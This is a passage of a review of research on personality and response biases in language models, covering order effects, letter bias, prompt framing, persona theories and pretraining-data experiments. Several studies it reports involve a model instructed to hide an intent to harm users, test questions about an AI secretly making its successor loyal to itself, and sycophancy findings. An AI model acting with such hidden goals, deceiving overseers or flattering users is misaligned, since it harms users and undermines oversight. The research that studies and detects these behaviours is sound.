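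The project began as a smaller study, *Personality at Scale*, which Tosato, Lemay and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2024. They gave the BFI to 13 tuned models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with its questions in 100 random orders, and again found that larger models had less variable scores. *LLMs and Personalities*, an abstract of the same work, treats the effect of question order as a challenge to the idea of a stable personality.

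In the workshop paper, models with fewer than 5 billion parameters often gave invalid responses, which the researchers left blank. For Gemma 2B, they instead replaced "N/A" answers with 2.5, which they called neutral although the midpoint of the scale is 3. Even after tuning, then, the apparent traits of the smallest models depend partly on how researchers handle missing data. Base models would probably give invalid answers to such prompts more often.

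### The Qwen 2.5 series from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters

Comparing models from different developers mixes the effect of size with differences in training. Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *R.U.Psycho*, reduced this problem by giving the BFI to seven tuned models from one series, Qwen 2.5, with 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Each model gave 11,000 answers, equal to 250 questionnaires. The prompts asked it to answer as a person with a title, such as "Ms." or "Mr.", and a surname common in one of five ethnic groups. The models wrote their answers freely at temperature 1.0.

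Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with size, and neuroticism generally fell. Extraversion and openness were roughly constant, but only if the smaller models are set aside as "potentially unstable outliers". Setting them aside hides the result most relevant to a question about small models, though it may be reasonable for describing the larger ones. All seven models ran in a compressed 4-bit form to save memory, which may have affected some sizes more than others.

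The same paper tests whether models make the same choice when a dilemma is given a different story. The models first decided whether to divert a runaway trolley, then faced an equivalent dilemma about an aeroplane. The table gives the percentage of responses in which each model chose to act.

| Tuned model | Trolley | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 38.4 | 54.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 1.2 | 61.2 |
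| Qwen 2.5 3B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100.0 | 45.6 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter model almost never diverted the trolley but usually acted in the aeroplane version. The 3-billion-parameter model acted every time in both. The largest model neither consistently acted nor consistently refrained, so stability did not simply increase with size. One moral dilemma is a narrow test, and the trolley problem may have appeared many times in the models' training data. Still, the results show that a small tuned model can answer more consistently across two stories than a model 24 times larger.

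When Schelb and colleagues reversed the answer options and their labels on a depression questionnaire, the scores of Llama and GPT-4o mini fell enough to change their severity category, while Qwen's score rose slightly.

### Why a more desirable average may not be more stable

In PERSIST, as in the Qwen series, larger models scored as more agreeable and conscientious and less neurotic. Average scores can change without any change in their stability, so this trend alone doesn't show that a personality emerges as models grow.

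Suppose changing the order of the questions lowers a model's answer to "Is helpful and unselfish with others" by one point, leaves it unchanged, or raises it by one point, equally often. The table shows three models with this same order effect but different preferred answers.

| Preferred answer | Answers in three orders | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.00 | 0.82 |
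| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 4.00 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 4, 5, 5 | 4.67 | 0.47 |

The mean rises by a full point from the first row to the second, while the spread stays the same. In the third row, the model is as sensitive to order as before, but the spread falls by 42% because ratings cannot go above 5, which hides part of the effect.

Tosato and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They found that larger models had more extreme trait scores, outside the usual human range, and suggest that this may explain some of the lower variation in these models' answers. Researchers could check by comparing models only on items answered near the middle of the scale, or by measuring shifts in the underlying probabilities, which have no ceiling at 5. Until someone does, it remains uncertain whether larger models' answers vary less because their dispositions are firmer.

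None of these findings on tuned models carry over easily to base models. In Llama 2, the one base family with a clear comparison of sizes, larger models did not give more coherent answers.

### Agreement, rejection or social desirability

The best-known response bias in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Some models have it too. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* summarises work by Dorner and colleagues, who gave a later version of the BFI to three language models. The models agreed with both ordinary and reverse-keyed items, with a bias of up to 1.5 points.

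Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, asked five tuned models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, questions about legal texts in several forms. A neutral question might ask whether a clause is valid or void. Other forms were "Is this clause valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concluded that in English the models favour the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

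The published counts support another reading. For the "disagree" questions, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with the number of "void" answers to the neutral question, although "no" to a "disagree" question means that the clause is valid. The table instead sorts the answers to the 3,394 English questions by meaning and gives the percentage of answers in which each model rejected the option proposed in the question.

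| Tuned model | Neutral question | "Is it…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 41 | 59 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 20 | 62 | 78 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 12 | 29 | 53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48 | 63 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 37 | 63 | 57 |

All five models rejected the option more often in both of the other forms than in the neutral one. In the last column, rejecting it meant answering "yes", so the pattern looks more like a tendency not to endorse a suggested answer than a bias toward the word "no". Braun used only one wording for each form, and contract clauses are very different from personality items, so the result may not apply to questionnaires.

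The direction of the bias probably varies from model to model. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* found strong preferences for "yes" in some models and "no" in others, which agrees with the two-sided bias in the IPIP-NEO data. A researcher therefore has to measure each model's bias separately, because subtracting a standard amount of agreement won't correct a new model's scores.

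Reverse-keyed items can't remove social desirability bias. A respondent who wants to look good agrees with "Does a thorough job" and disagrees with "Tends to be lazy". This moves F up and R down, just as real conscientiousness would, so the decomposition counts it as trait. If all models share this bias equally, it also changes their average score without adding to the variation between them. The high share of bias that Meyer and colleagues found therefore does not rule out a common shift towards desirable answers.

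In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), Salecha, Ireland and colleagues showed that such a shift depends on how much of the test a model sees at once. They gave tuned models a 100-item Big Five test and varied the number of questions per prompt. With one question at a time, GPT-4's scores were fairly close to the midpoint, at 3.00 for extraversion and 2.87 for neuroticism. With 20 questions per prompt, extraversion rose to 3.74 and neuroticism fell to 2.02. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality test with over 90% accuracy.

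Asking ten questions per prompt instead of one changed scores more in newer models. Llama 2's scores changed by 0.18 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. Both models had 70 billion parameters, so size alone can't explain the difference. When the researchers reverse-keyed every item, GPT-4's shift fell by about half but kept its direction, so a tendency to agree with items can't fully explain the shift.

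These findings help explain why the IPIP-NEO study, which asked every question separately, found trait estimates near the midpoint. They also suggest that the continuing conversations in PERSIST made the larger models look more desirable than they would have otherwise. That can't be the only reason for the trend, because Schelb and colleagues asked each question in a separate prompt and still found that agreeableness and conscientiousness rose with size.

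Changing the response format can reduce socially desirable responding. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built a test from 30 pairs of statements, each pair combining two traits. The statements in a pair were about equally flattering, so models had little opportunity to look good by choosing one over the other. Nine tuned models showed much less socially desirable responding on this test than on ordinary rating scales, and their answers still largely matched the personalities described in the prompts. Because the test measured how well the models portrayed those personalities, it provides little evidence about how they respond by default.

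For base models, social desirability bias is probably a less serious concern than a preference for particular numbers or labels. Han and colleagues found that tuned models gave more socially desirable answers than their base versions, which suggests that much of this bias comes from tuning. A preference for particular numbers or labels can arise without tuning, since some numbers are more common in text.

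### Stable differences that questionnaires may miss

Even if answer habits dominate questionnaires, models might still differ in stable ways that the questionnaires don't detect. Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, looked for such differences in ratings of single words. Ten tuned models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 properties, such as how exciting, concrete or morally good each word is. Each model rated every word five times per property, for about 74.9 million ratings in total.

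The researchers divided the variance in ratings into four parts: the rating of each word shared across models, each model's general tendency to rate high or low, each model's departures from both on particular words, and noise. These departures accounted for 16.9% of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's departures on 13 of the properties predicted its departures on the remaining one better than other models' ratings did.

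This is good evidence that tuned models can differ in ways that a general preference for high numbers can't explain. It is less clear that the differences amount to dispositions. Each model rated the words for a given property with the same prompt every time, so the study doesn't show that the opinions would stay the same if the wording changed. Kriegmair and Wulff also leave open whether the opinions predict behaviour. The smallest of the ten models had 14 billion parameters.

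## How the framing of the prompt changes a base model's answers

Fixed prompts, like those Kriegmair and Wulff used, limit a study of base models more than a study of tuned models, because a base model has only the text to indicate what kind of document it is continuing and who is writing it.

### One item in three templates

The table puts the BFI item "Is talkative" into three templates. The continuations are invented.

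| Template | Text the model receives | Documents it resembles | Possible continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare sentence | "I see myself as someone who is" | A blog post, a dating profile, a novel | "shy at first", "always late" |
| Numbered questionnaire | A five-point scale, then "1. Is talkative" | A blank form, a completed survey, a psychology textbook | "2. Tends to find fault with others", or a digit |
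| Labelled dialogue | The label "Human", the question "Are you talkative?", then the label "Assistant" | A chatbot transcript, an article about AI, a science-fiction story | "I enjoy a good conversation", "As an AI, I don't have a personality" |

When the prompt is only a bare sentence, the writer could be almost anyone. The model assigns most of the probability to words unrelated to talkativeness, so a researcher has to compare the probabilities of a few chosen words, such as "talkative" and "quiet".

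The question is clearer in the questionnaire, but a digit is a likely continuation only if someone has filled in the form, which log-probability scoring in effect assumes.

The dialogue introduces a character. The label "Assistant" suggests a polite and helpful speaker, possibly a machine, so the model's answer to "Are you talkative?" depends on what such a speaker would probably reply.

A prompt can imply a very different document from the one the researcher had in mind. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6, a tuned model, the sentence "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. It produced closing brackets and metadata rather than a poem, as if the sentence were text inside a Python notebook file.

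In symbols, a text predictor's answer is an average over the documents that the prompt might belong to:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(document | prompt) × P(answer | document, prompt)

Suppose a model predicts a 40% chance that an ordinary survey respondent agrees with "is talkative", and a 90% chance that a chatbot does. If a questionnaire template makes the writer 80% likely to be a respondent and 20% likely to be a chatbot, the overall chance of agreement is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.50. If dialogue labels change those probabilities to 10% and 90%, the chance of agreement becomes 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.85. The model now looks extraverted, although its predictions for each kind of writer have not changed.

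The last words of the prompt can matter as much as its general format. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) describes templates for making base models imitate people online without instructions. For Reddit, the prompt was a thread title and a series of posts, ending with the username of the person to imitate. For conversations with chatbots, it ended with the label "User", so the model wrote the human's next message. Ending the same transcript with "Assistant" would prompt the model to write the chatbot's reply instead.

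### A survey profile that came from the letter A

A template alone can create a profile, whatever the questions ask. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested 43 models with 110 million to 175 billion parameters. The base models included GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Pythia, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3, and the tuned models included Llama 2 Chat and GPT-4. The 25 questions came from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey and covered demographics such as sex, income and health insurance, so the study is evidence about the multiple-choice format rather than about personality traits.

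Each prompt consisted of a question, a lettered list of options and the word "Answer:". The researchers read each letter's share of the probability and measured how evenly a model spread its answers over the k options, using normalised entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k

H is 0 if one option has all the probability and 1 if every option has the same share.

With the options in their original order, larger base models gave more even answers, and each model's entropy was similar across questions. But the entropy of people's answers varies by question. Americans split almost equally when asked their sex, while most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past 12 months. A model that used the content of the questions should have had high entropy on the first and low entropy on the second.

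To find the cause, the researchers shuffled the options while keeping the letters in alphabetical order. An unbiased model would choose A as often as any other letter. All the models had a substantial bias involving A. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which tended to give the same letter every time. The bias was about as strong in tuned models as in base models.

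Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspected that the models favoured "A" because it often begins an English sentence. When they relabelled option B as "I", which begins sentences even more often, the small models switched to preferring "I". When they used letters that are about equally frequent, such as R, S and N, the preference for particular letters weakened somewhat, but the preference for options in particular positions became much stronger.

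When the researchers averaged each base model's answers over the different orders, the entropy was close to 1 for every question and every size of model, so the trend with size disappeared. Tuned models' answers varied more from question to question, but they were closer to an even split than to the census. For GPT-4, the most human-like of the tuned models, only 6 of the 25 answers were closer to the census than to an even split.

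For the open models, the researchers repeated the experiments with other prompts. Some added an instruction or named the survey. One was an interview with the labels "Interviewer" and "Me", and another was a dialogue between "Human" and "Assistant". The main results stayed the same. So even templates that suggest very different writers may have little effect if the model still has to choose from a lettered list.

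A model that spreads its probability evenly across the possible answers can also falsely appear to resemble a particular group of people, because it will look most like whichever group is most evenly divided. Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models' opinions were closest to those of people who were politically moderate, on lower incomes, and Protestant or Roman Catholic. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues later found that these were the groups whose answers were closest to an even split. Personality research carries the same risk, because a score near the middle of the scale can look like an average person's personality.

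These results describe older models, and recent base models that have trained on instruction data may handle lettered lists better.

### What an average over orders can hide

Even answers after shuffling don't prove that a model has no leaning, because a strong letter preference can hide one, just as a habit of choosing high numbers can. Let c be a model's leaning towards agreement with a statement and b its preference for the letter A, both in log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of disagreeing). If the two effects simply add up, then:

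log-odds of agreeing = c + b, when "agree" is option A

log-odds of agreeing = c − b, when "agree" is option B

In the table, c is always 1, which is a clear leaning towards agreement. Only the letter preference changes.

| Letter preference b | Agreement when "agree" is A | Agreement when "agree" is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 2 | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 1.8% | 51% |

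The average probability in the last row is almost exactly even, although the leaning is as strong as in the first row. Averaging the log-odds instead would give 1 in every row and so recover the leaning.

Real models may not combine the two effects so neatly. But the bias was strongest in the small models, where the question matters most, so the shuffled results are weakest there as evidence against a leaning. They do show that earlier differences between base models came mainly from how the researchers ordered and labelled the options.

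### Dialogue labels and the assistant character

Dialogue templates can produce a different kind of profile. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic used language models to write 154 sets of test questions. Many asked whether a given statement was something the respondent would say. They put the questions in a dialogue between a human and an assistant and tested models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Some of the models had no training on human preferences, and the rest had varying amounts.

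They emphasised trends with model size in sycophancy and stated goals, not in the Big Five. When a user described their background and opinions, larger models more often gave the answer the user would prefer. This happened about as often in models without preference training as in models with it.

A model trained only to predict text was never rewarded for pleasing users, so its tendency to agree with them probably comes from the text it learned from. People who talk to each other online often hold the same opinions, and an assistant in a transcript often goes along with the user. If so, the template leads the model to write as an agreeable character. The models all came from one company, though, and base models trained on other text may behave differently.

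Before tuning became standard, developers used this effect to make a base model act as a rough assistant by giving it a prompt that looked like a conversation with one. Marks and colleagues describe an early version in which the prompt began with 14 example conversations showing a helpful assistant.

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) partly separates the effect of a chat template from the effect of tuning. It compared eight pairs of base and tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Ten of the prompts invited the model to describe itself, for example by explaining what it was computing as it wrote. Each model answered each prompt ten times, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the text denied having feelings or abilities ("I'm just a language model") or claimed an inner life ("I feel").

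| Model and format | Denied feelings or abilities | Claimed an inner life |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Tuned, chat template | 53% | 1% |

The chat template made denials more common and claims of an inner life less common in all eight tuned models. The same network's self-descriptions could therefore differ considerably depending on the formatting around the question. The first two rows use the same format, so the difference between them comes from tuning.

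The table has no row for base models with a chat template. The usual templates contain special markers that a base model may never have learned. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the 1.7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 produced gibberish when a prompt contained these markers. Ordinary words such as "User" and "Assistant" avoid this problem, so a fair comparison would add those words to the base models' prompts and change nothing else. Until researchers run that comparison, Maczan's results show how strongly a template affects small tuned models and only suggest what it might do to their base versions.

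The 12% figure shows that even without dialogue labels, small base models sometimes wrote as an AI that denied having feelings. The prompts mentioned generating a response, which hinted at a machine, and recent training text contains many examples of chatbots describing themselves. Researchers have tried more explicit openings, such as "You are an AI", on models with 6.9 billion parameters.

### Role, framing and pressure in one pair of Qwen models

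Multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions leave little room for a character to show. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had models write answers to moral dilemmas instead. Their main study covers ten tuned models, but an appendix compares the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, neither of which is small at 32 billion parameters. The study measured values, such as power, security and benevolence, rather than the Big Five.

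In one dilemma, a country plans a water project that would secure its dominance over the region but devastate its neighbours' environment. GPT-4o rated each answer on how closely the writer resembled someone who holds a particular value (1 to 6) and on whether the text defended or criticised that value (+2 to −2). The researchers varied the prompts in three ways.

The first was the role. Some prompts told the model to answer as someone who supported the value, others as someone who supported the competing value, and the rest gave no role. Both versions of Qwen wrote answers closest to the value when the role supported it and furthest from it when the role opposed it. So the base model could follow a role in prose, whereas biographies barely changed how the base models tested by Serapio-García and colleagues rated statements. The roles were also much more direct than the biographies. Describing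 someone as a strategist who wants to maximise state power indicates their values more clearly than describing someone as a gardener indicates their extraversion.

The researchers also prompted the models to discuss either the benefits or the harms of a value. When asked about harms, the base model still wrote favourably about universalism, which covers tolerance and concern for all people (an average of +0.15), but unfavourably about power (−0.67). The tuned model showed the same pattern more strongly (+0.58 and −1.35). This is some evidence that a base model's answers can go against the direction of a prompt. But the model could answer this way without holding any values of its own, since ordinary writing probably defends tolerance more often than the pursuit of power.

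The last change added time pressure to the prompt, which stated that delay would be disastrous and required an immediate choice between two options. The table shows how much each value's priority rose or fell compared with the ordinary dilemmas. The second column gives the value's place in each pair in the published list of scenarios.

| Value | Place in the pair | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
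| Power | First | +2.97 | +0.77 |
| Stimulation | First | +0.39 | −0.49 |
| Hedonism | First | +0.30 | −0.96 |
| Conformity | Second | −1.34 | +0.40 |
| Universalism | Second | −1.87 | +0.07 |

Under the pressure prompt, the base model's answers shifted sharply towards power and away from concern for others, but this may reflect the prompt's genre rather than a change in the model's priorities. The prompt opens with an urgent update from a commander and says that nobody else has the power to act. A base model predicts how a text will continue, and this one resembles a thriller or a war game, where characters often put power first.

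The prompt labels the two options A and B, so a preference for the letter A could also explain the result. If the prompt kept the order in the scenario list, favouring A would raise the values that come first and lower those that come second. All five of the base model's changes in the table go in that direction, but only one of the tuned model's does. Swapping the options would test this explanation.

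Zhang and colleagues call the comparison exploratory and point out that one pair of models from one family can't establish what tuning does in general.

### The persona selection model

These framing effects fit a view of language models that several writers had set out by 2023. Andreas argued that a text predictor infers the properties of whoever is writing. In 2022, the pseudonymous writer janus described such models as simulators, which produce characters without being any of them. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* developed a similar idea the following year.

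Marks and colleagues collected evidence for what they call the persona selection model, their version of an idea they say is not new. They compare a base model to an author who has to understand the psychology of many characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Later training refines one character, the Assistant, which is what users mostly interact with. They regard a base model's portrayal of the Assistant before this training as "pure roleplay".

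This view implies that a base model's prompt selects the character, or at least narrows the range of possible characters. A questionnaire score then describes the kind of respondent the questionnaire suggests.

Marks and colleagues are confident that personas are an important part of how AI assistants behave, but they state two uncertainties. They don't know how complete the explanation is, or whether it will still hold as developers do more training after the base stage. They illustrate the first uncertainty with a range of possibilities:

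- On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the tuned model has alien goals of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask.
- On the "router" view, a simple mechanism switches between characters and can serve a goal that none of them has, such as keeping the user engaged.
- On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulator, and only the characters have goals.

Marks and colleagues say people typically think of base models in the last of these ways. They mention the more extreme possibility that even a base model is an agent with its own goals, but set it aside without arguing against it.

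A serious objection to the theory is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If a base model's personality scores stay the same across prompts, proponents can say that one character is especially common. If the scores change, they can say that the prompts selected different characters, and if the scores make no sense, that the model portrayed its character badly. Marks and colleagues themselves gave this last kind of explanation when Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself about whether 3 + 5 = 8, suggesting that the model was trying and failing to portray a consistent character.

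Small models' preference for the letter A is harder for the persona theory to explain. The evidence links this preference to how often the letter begins a sentence, and assuming that the model is playing a character adds nothing to that explanation. Personas may explain how base models continue text with a recognisable writer, but many questionnaire answers from small models have a simpler cause.

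The objection is weaker when researchers predict the result in advance. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, reasoned that if tuned models' characters come from pretraining, a base model should be able to recognise them. Amram told the tuned version of Olmo 3 7B to secretly want to harm the user but to act helpfully, then collected its answers to everyday dilemmas and removed any that gave the secret away. Amram then used the base version to compute how probable each answer was after a description of a secretly harmful assistant and after a neutral description.

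With 30 answers at a time, this comparison scored the secretly harmful source above an ordinary one in about 94% of pairings, when chance would be 50%. The tuned model did worse than chance when asked directly which instructions had produced the answers. A short description can therefore change a small base model's predictions in a specific way, even for text that looks harmless. This supports the claim that such models can represent many characters, but doesn't show whether they favour one by default.

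### Telling a hidden default from no default

A prompt can elicit a disposition by letting an existing tendency show, mask it with something stronger, or supply a tendency the model doesn't otherwise have. Testing a single template can't show which of these is happening, but several kinds of comparison can help.

One way to change the framing is to change the speaker. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a human offers an AI one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and stopped it just before the result. One task was among those that the tuned Claude Sonnet 4.5 most prefers, and the other among those it most avoids. The human reports the result, so the Assistant's preferences should make no difference. Yet across 50 versions of the prompt, the tuned model gave a higher probability to the result that led to the preferred task. The base model typically gave each result a probability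 of about 50%.

The tuned model's preference had spread beyond its own character, as a general disposition would. The base model showed no such effect, but the test could easily have missed one because the researchers chose the tasks to match the tuned model's preferences, and the base model might have had different ones. A personality version of the test could end the same conversation with either "User" or "Assistant" and compare how agreeable the next message is. A similar leaning in both speakers would be better evidence of a default than a leaning in the Assistant alone.

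Asking several questions in one document would test whether the model maintains a character. Suppose Model A writes half of its documents as an outgoing person, who gives the outgoing answer to 90% of items, and half as a reserved person, who gives it to 10%. Model B has no characters and gives the outgoing answer half the time, regardless of what came before. Both models look neutral on any single item, because each gives the outgoing answer 50% of the time overall. But two answers from the same document match 82% of the time for Model A (0.9² + 0.1²) and 50% of the time for Model B.

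Neither model has a default level of extraversion, but only Model A can sustain a character. The main questionnaire studies of base models presented every item separately, so they could not have detected this difference. If the items were presented in a series, reverse-keyed items would help distinguish a model that sustains a consistent character from one that merely copies its earlier answers.

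Researchers could also measure how much description a prompt needs to make a model's writing outgoing or reserved. If the model is outgoing by default, a brief description should make its writing outgoing, while making it reserved should take more. The same difference would appear if outgoing writers were simply more common in the training text, but the model could still have a disposition, since a tendency can persist across wordings and tasks whatever its origin. Evidence against a disposition would be a model that leaned towards outgoing writers in forum posts and reserved writers in novels, because the tendency would then depend on the genre.

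All of these tests rely on hints in the prompt. Researchers can avoid adding more hints by changing a base model's internal activations to make it act more like an assistant, but they still need to give it some text to continue.

The table shows how a researcher might interpret different patterns after correcting for letters and option order.

| Pattern in the answers | Most likely interpretation |
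|---|---|
| The same leaning in prose, questionnaires and dialogue, whoever is speaking | A default |
| The same leaning in prose and dialogue, but even answers in lettered lists | A default that the lists mask |
| A leaning only after the label "Assistant" | A character that the label brings out |
| Opposite leanings in different genres | No general default |
| Even answers everywhere, including on questions with obvious answers | The model can't use the formats, so its disposition remains unknown |

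To recognise the case in the last row, researchers need to include questions with obvious answers in the same format. The census question about giving birth partly served this purpose.

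## Training 6.9-billion-parameter models on different text

To isolate how training text affects a model's tendencies, researchers have to train models that are otherwise alike. Changing a prompt shows how a model's answers depend on context, but not where its tendencies came from. Released models such as Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B differ in training text, design and many details of training, and any of these could explain a difference in their scores.

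In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained base models of 6.9 billion parameters on different text. They varied how much text about AI the training data contained and whether it showed AI systems behaving well or badly. They then gave the models a personality test and a set of questions about how an AI should act.

### Four versions of the training data

All the models had the same architecture and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The table shows the four main versions.

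| Model | Text about AI |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Whatever the web text contained |
| Filtered | Most of it removed |
| Misalignment upsampled | Unfiltered, plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI chooses a harmful action |
| Alignment upsampled | Unfiltered, plus about 1% synthetic documents in which an AI rejects such an action |

The researchers also trained a filtered model with the good examples added. The synthetic documents included research papers, news articles, lectures and film plots.

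If two of these models behave differently, the difference in their training text is the likely cause, but the control is not perfect. The filter was a list of blocked terms that flagged 9.3% of the web text, which must have included much besides discussions of AI. The researchers replaced the flagged text by repeating other documents. They also trained each version only once, because a full run took about 20,000 GPU hours, so a small difference between two models could be due to chance in training, though a large one is unlikely to be.

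The researchers included 1 billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in the midtraining data to make the models familiar with the test format. These models should therefore handle lettered options better than the older base models that mostly answered "A".

### Choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action

Each of 4,174 questions described a situation facing an AI and offered two actions. In one question, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own. Tice and colleagues call actions like the second misaligned, and a model's misalignment rate is how often it picks them.

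Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions using articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 using a textbook. The researchers generated the synthetic documents only from the article questions, about 2,800 per question in each direction. The textbook questions test whether the effect extends to situations the documents did not cover.

| Base model | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
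| Unfiltered | 0.447 | 0.396 |
| Filtered | 0.309 | 0.217 |
| Filtered, good examples added | 0.042 | 0.040 |
| Unfiltered, good examples added | 0.092 | 0.059 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added | 0.508 | 0.401 |
| Unfiltered, good examples added at the very end | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| Unfiltered, bad examples added at the very end | 0.735 | 0.679 |

The good examples had a very large effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. Bad examples spread throughout training raised the rate only slightly, and only on the article questions. They had much more effect at the end of training, where 500 million tokens raised the rate more than 5.5 billion tokens spread throughout. A base model's tendency can therefore depend heavily on the last text it trained on.

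A model that chose its answers at random would have a misalignment rate of 0.5. The rates of 0.009 and 0.735 clearly differ from what random choice would produce. The unfiltered model's 0.447 is harder to interpret, because a mild preference for misaligned actions in some situations would produce a similar rate, and so would confusion about the questions.

### Eight prompts and the first option

Each figure in the table is an average over eight prompts, which consist of four wordings, each with the two options in both orders. The wordings differ slightly, for example in whether they include the heading "Options:" and where they place the instruction to reply with a letter. All four begin by telling the model that it is an artificial intelligence and end with "Answer: (".

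The standard errors across the eight prompts are 0.02 or less. For the unfiltered model, this means results for individual prompts differed from the average by about 0.06, which is modest compared with the gaps between models. But the prompts differ only slightly in layout, and none is a story, a forum post or a conversation between people.

Tice and colleagues also measured how often each model picked the first option. For most prompts, the share was between 40% and 60%. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias.

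A short calculation shows how much such a bias could matter. Suppose a model picks the first option on a share *s* of questions without regard to content, and picks the misaligned action at a rate *m* on the rest. Then:

share of first options = 0.5 + 0.5*s*

measured misalignment rate = 0.5*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*

If a model picks the first option 60% of the time, *s* is 0.2, and a true rate of 0.309 would appear as 0.347. A bias of that size would explain only about a quarter of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models. However, a model that answers at random also picks the first option half the time, so a low order bias does not show that a model understood the question.

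### How TRAIT turns questionnaire items into situations

To measure personality, the researchers used TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test, which is built from the BFI and the Short Dark Triad. The Short Dark Triad covers three antisocial traits: Machiavellianism (cynicism and calculated manipulation), narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement) and psychopathy (impulsiveness and lack of empathy). The Big Five covers such behaviour only indirectly, mainly through low agreeableness.

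The construction took several steps, most of which used GPT-4:

1. GPT-4 expanded the 71 items of the two questionnaires into 1,600 more specific descriptions, 200 for each of the eight traits. "I'm outgoing and sociable" led to a preference for sociable hobbies over solitary ones.
2. For each description, the researchers drew 20 everyday events from a large database, and GPT-4 kept the five most relevant.
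3. GPT-4 turned each event into a situation and a question. In one, someone who walks to clear their mind finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful, and asks what to do.
4. GPT-4 wrote four possible answers. Two suit a person high in the trait, such as inviting a friend to a mindfulness class, and two suit a person low in it, such as walking alone.

Two people trained in psychology labelled the answers in a sample of 200 questions as high or low, and their labels matched the intended ones 97.5% of the time. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it chooses a high answer, so choosing at random would score about 50%.

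This format avoids asking a text predictor to rate itself. But in many questions a person asks for advice, so a high extraversion score shows that the model favours sociable advice, not necessarily that its own writing is outgoing.

Lee and colleagues also measured how often changes that should not matter switched an answer between high and low. They tested eight tuned models, GPT-3.5 and seven models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. On the Big Five questions, the three prompt templates failed to agree 31.6% of the time, reversing the positions of the high and low answers changed the result 33.5% of the time, and paraphrasing the question changed it 24.5% of the time. On the Dark Triad questions, the figures were 28.1%, 28.2% and 16.8%, respectively. Reversing the scale on the BFI changed 62.0% of answers. TRAIT is therefore more stable than the BFI, but about a third of its answers still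 depend on the template or the order of the answers.

### Five small base models on TRAIT

The same study scored five small base models under three prompt templates. The table gives each model's average score, with the lowest and highest of the three in brackets.

| Trait | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 71 (67–74) | 75 (65–87) | 67 (59–74) | 69 (67–72) | 57 (51–64) |
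| Conscientiousness | 86 (84–89) | 86 (81–91) | 72 (58–81) | 76 (73–78) | 60 (51–70) |
| Extraversion | 41 (30–48) | 48 (38–65) | 55 (50–60) | 55 (50–59) | 56 (53–60) |
| Agreeableness | 74 (66–80) | 72 (67–75) | 59 (49–74) | 53 (50–58) | 56 (48–65) |
| Neuroticism | 18 (17–19) | 22 (19–24) | 29 (17–43) | 34 (20–47) | 40 (30–47) |
| Machiavellianism | 23 (14–31) | 21 (17–23) | 35 (29–38) | 43 (40–48) | 50 (49–50) |
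| Narcissism | 19 (7–30) | 18 (9–25) | 41 (25–51) | 42 (37–46) | 55 (45–62) |
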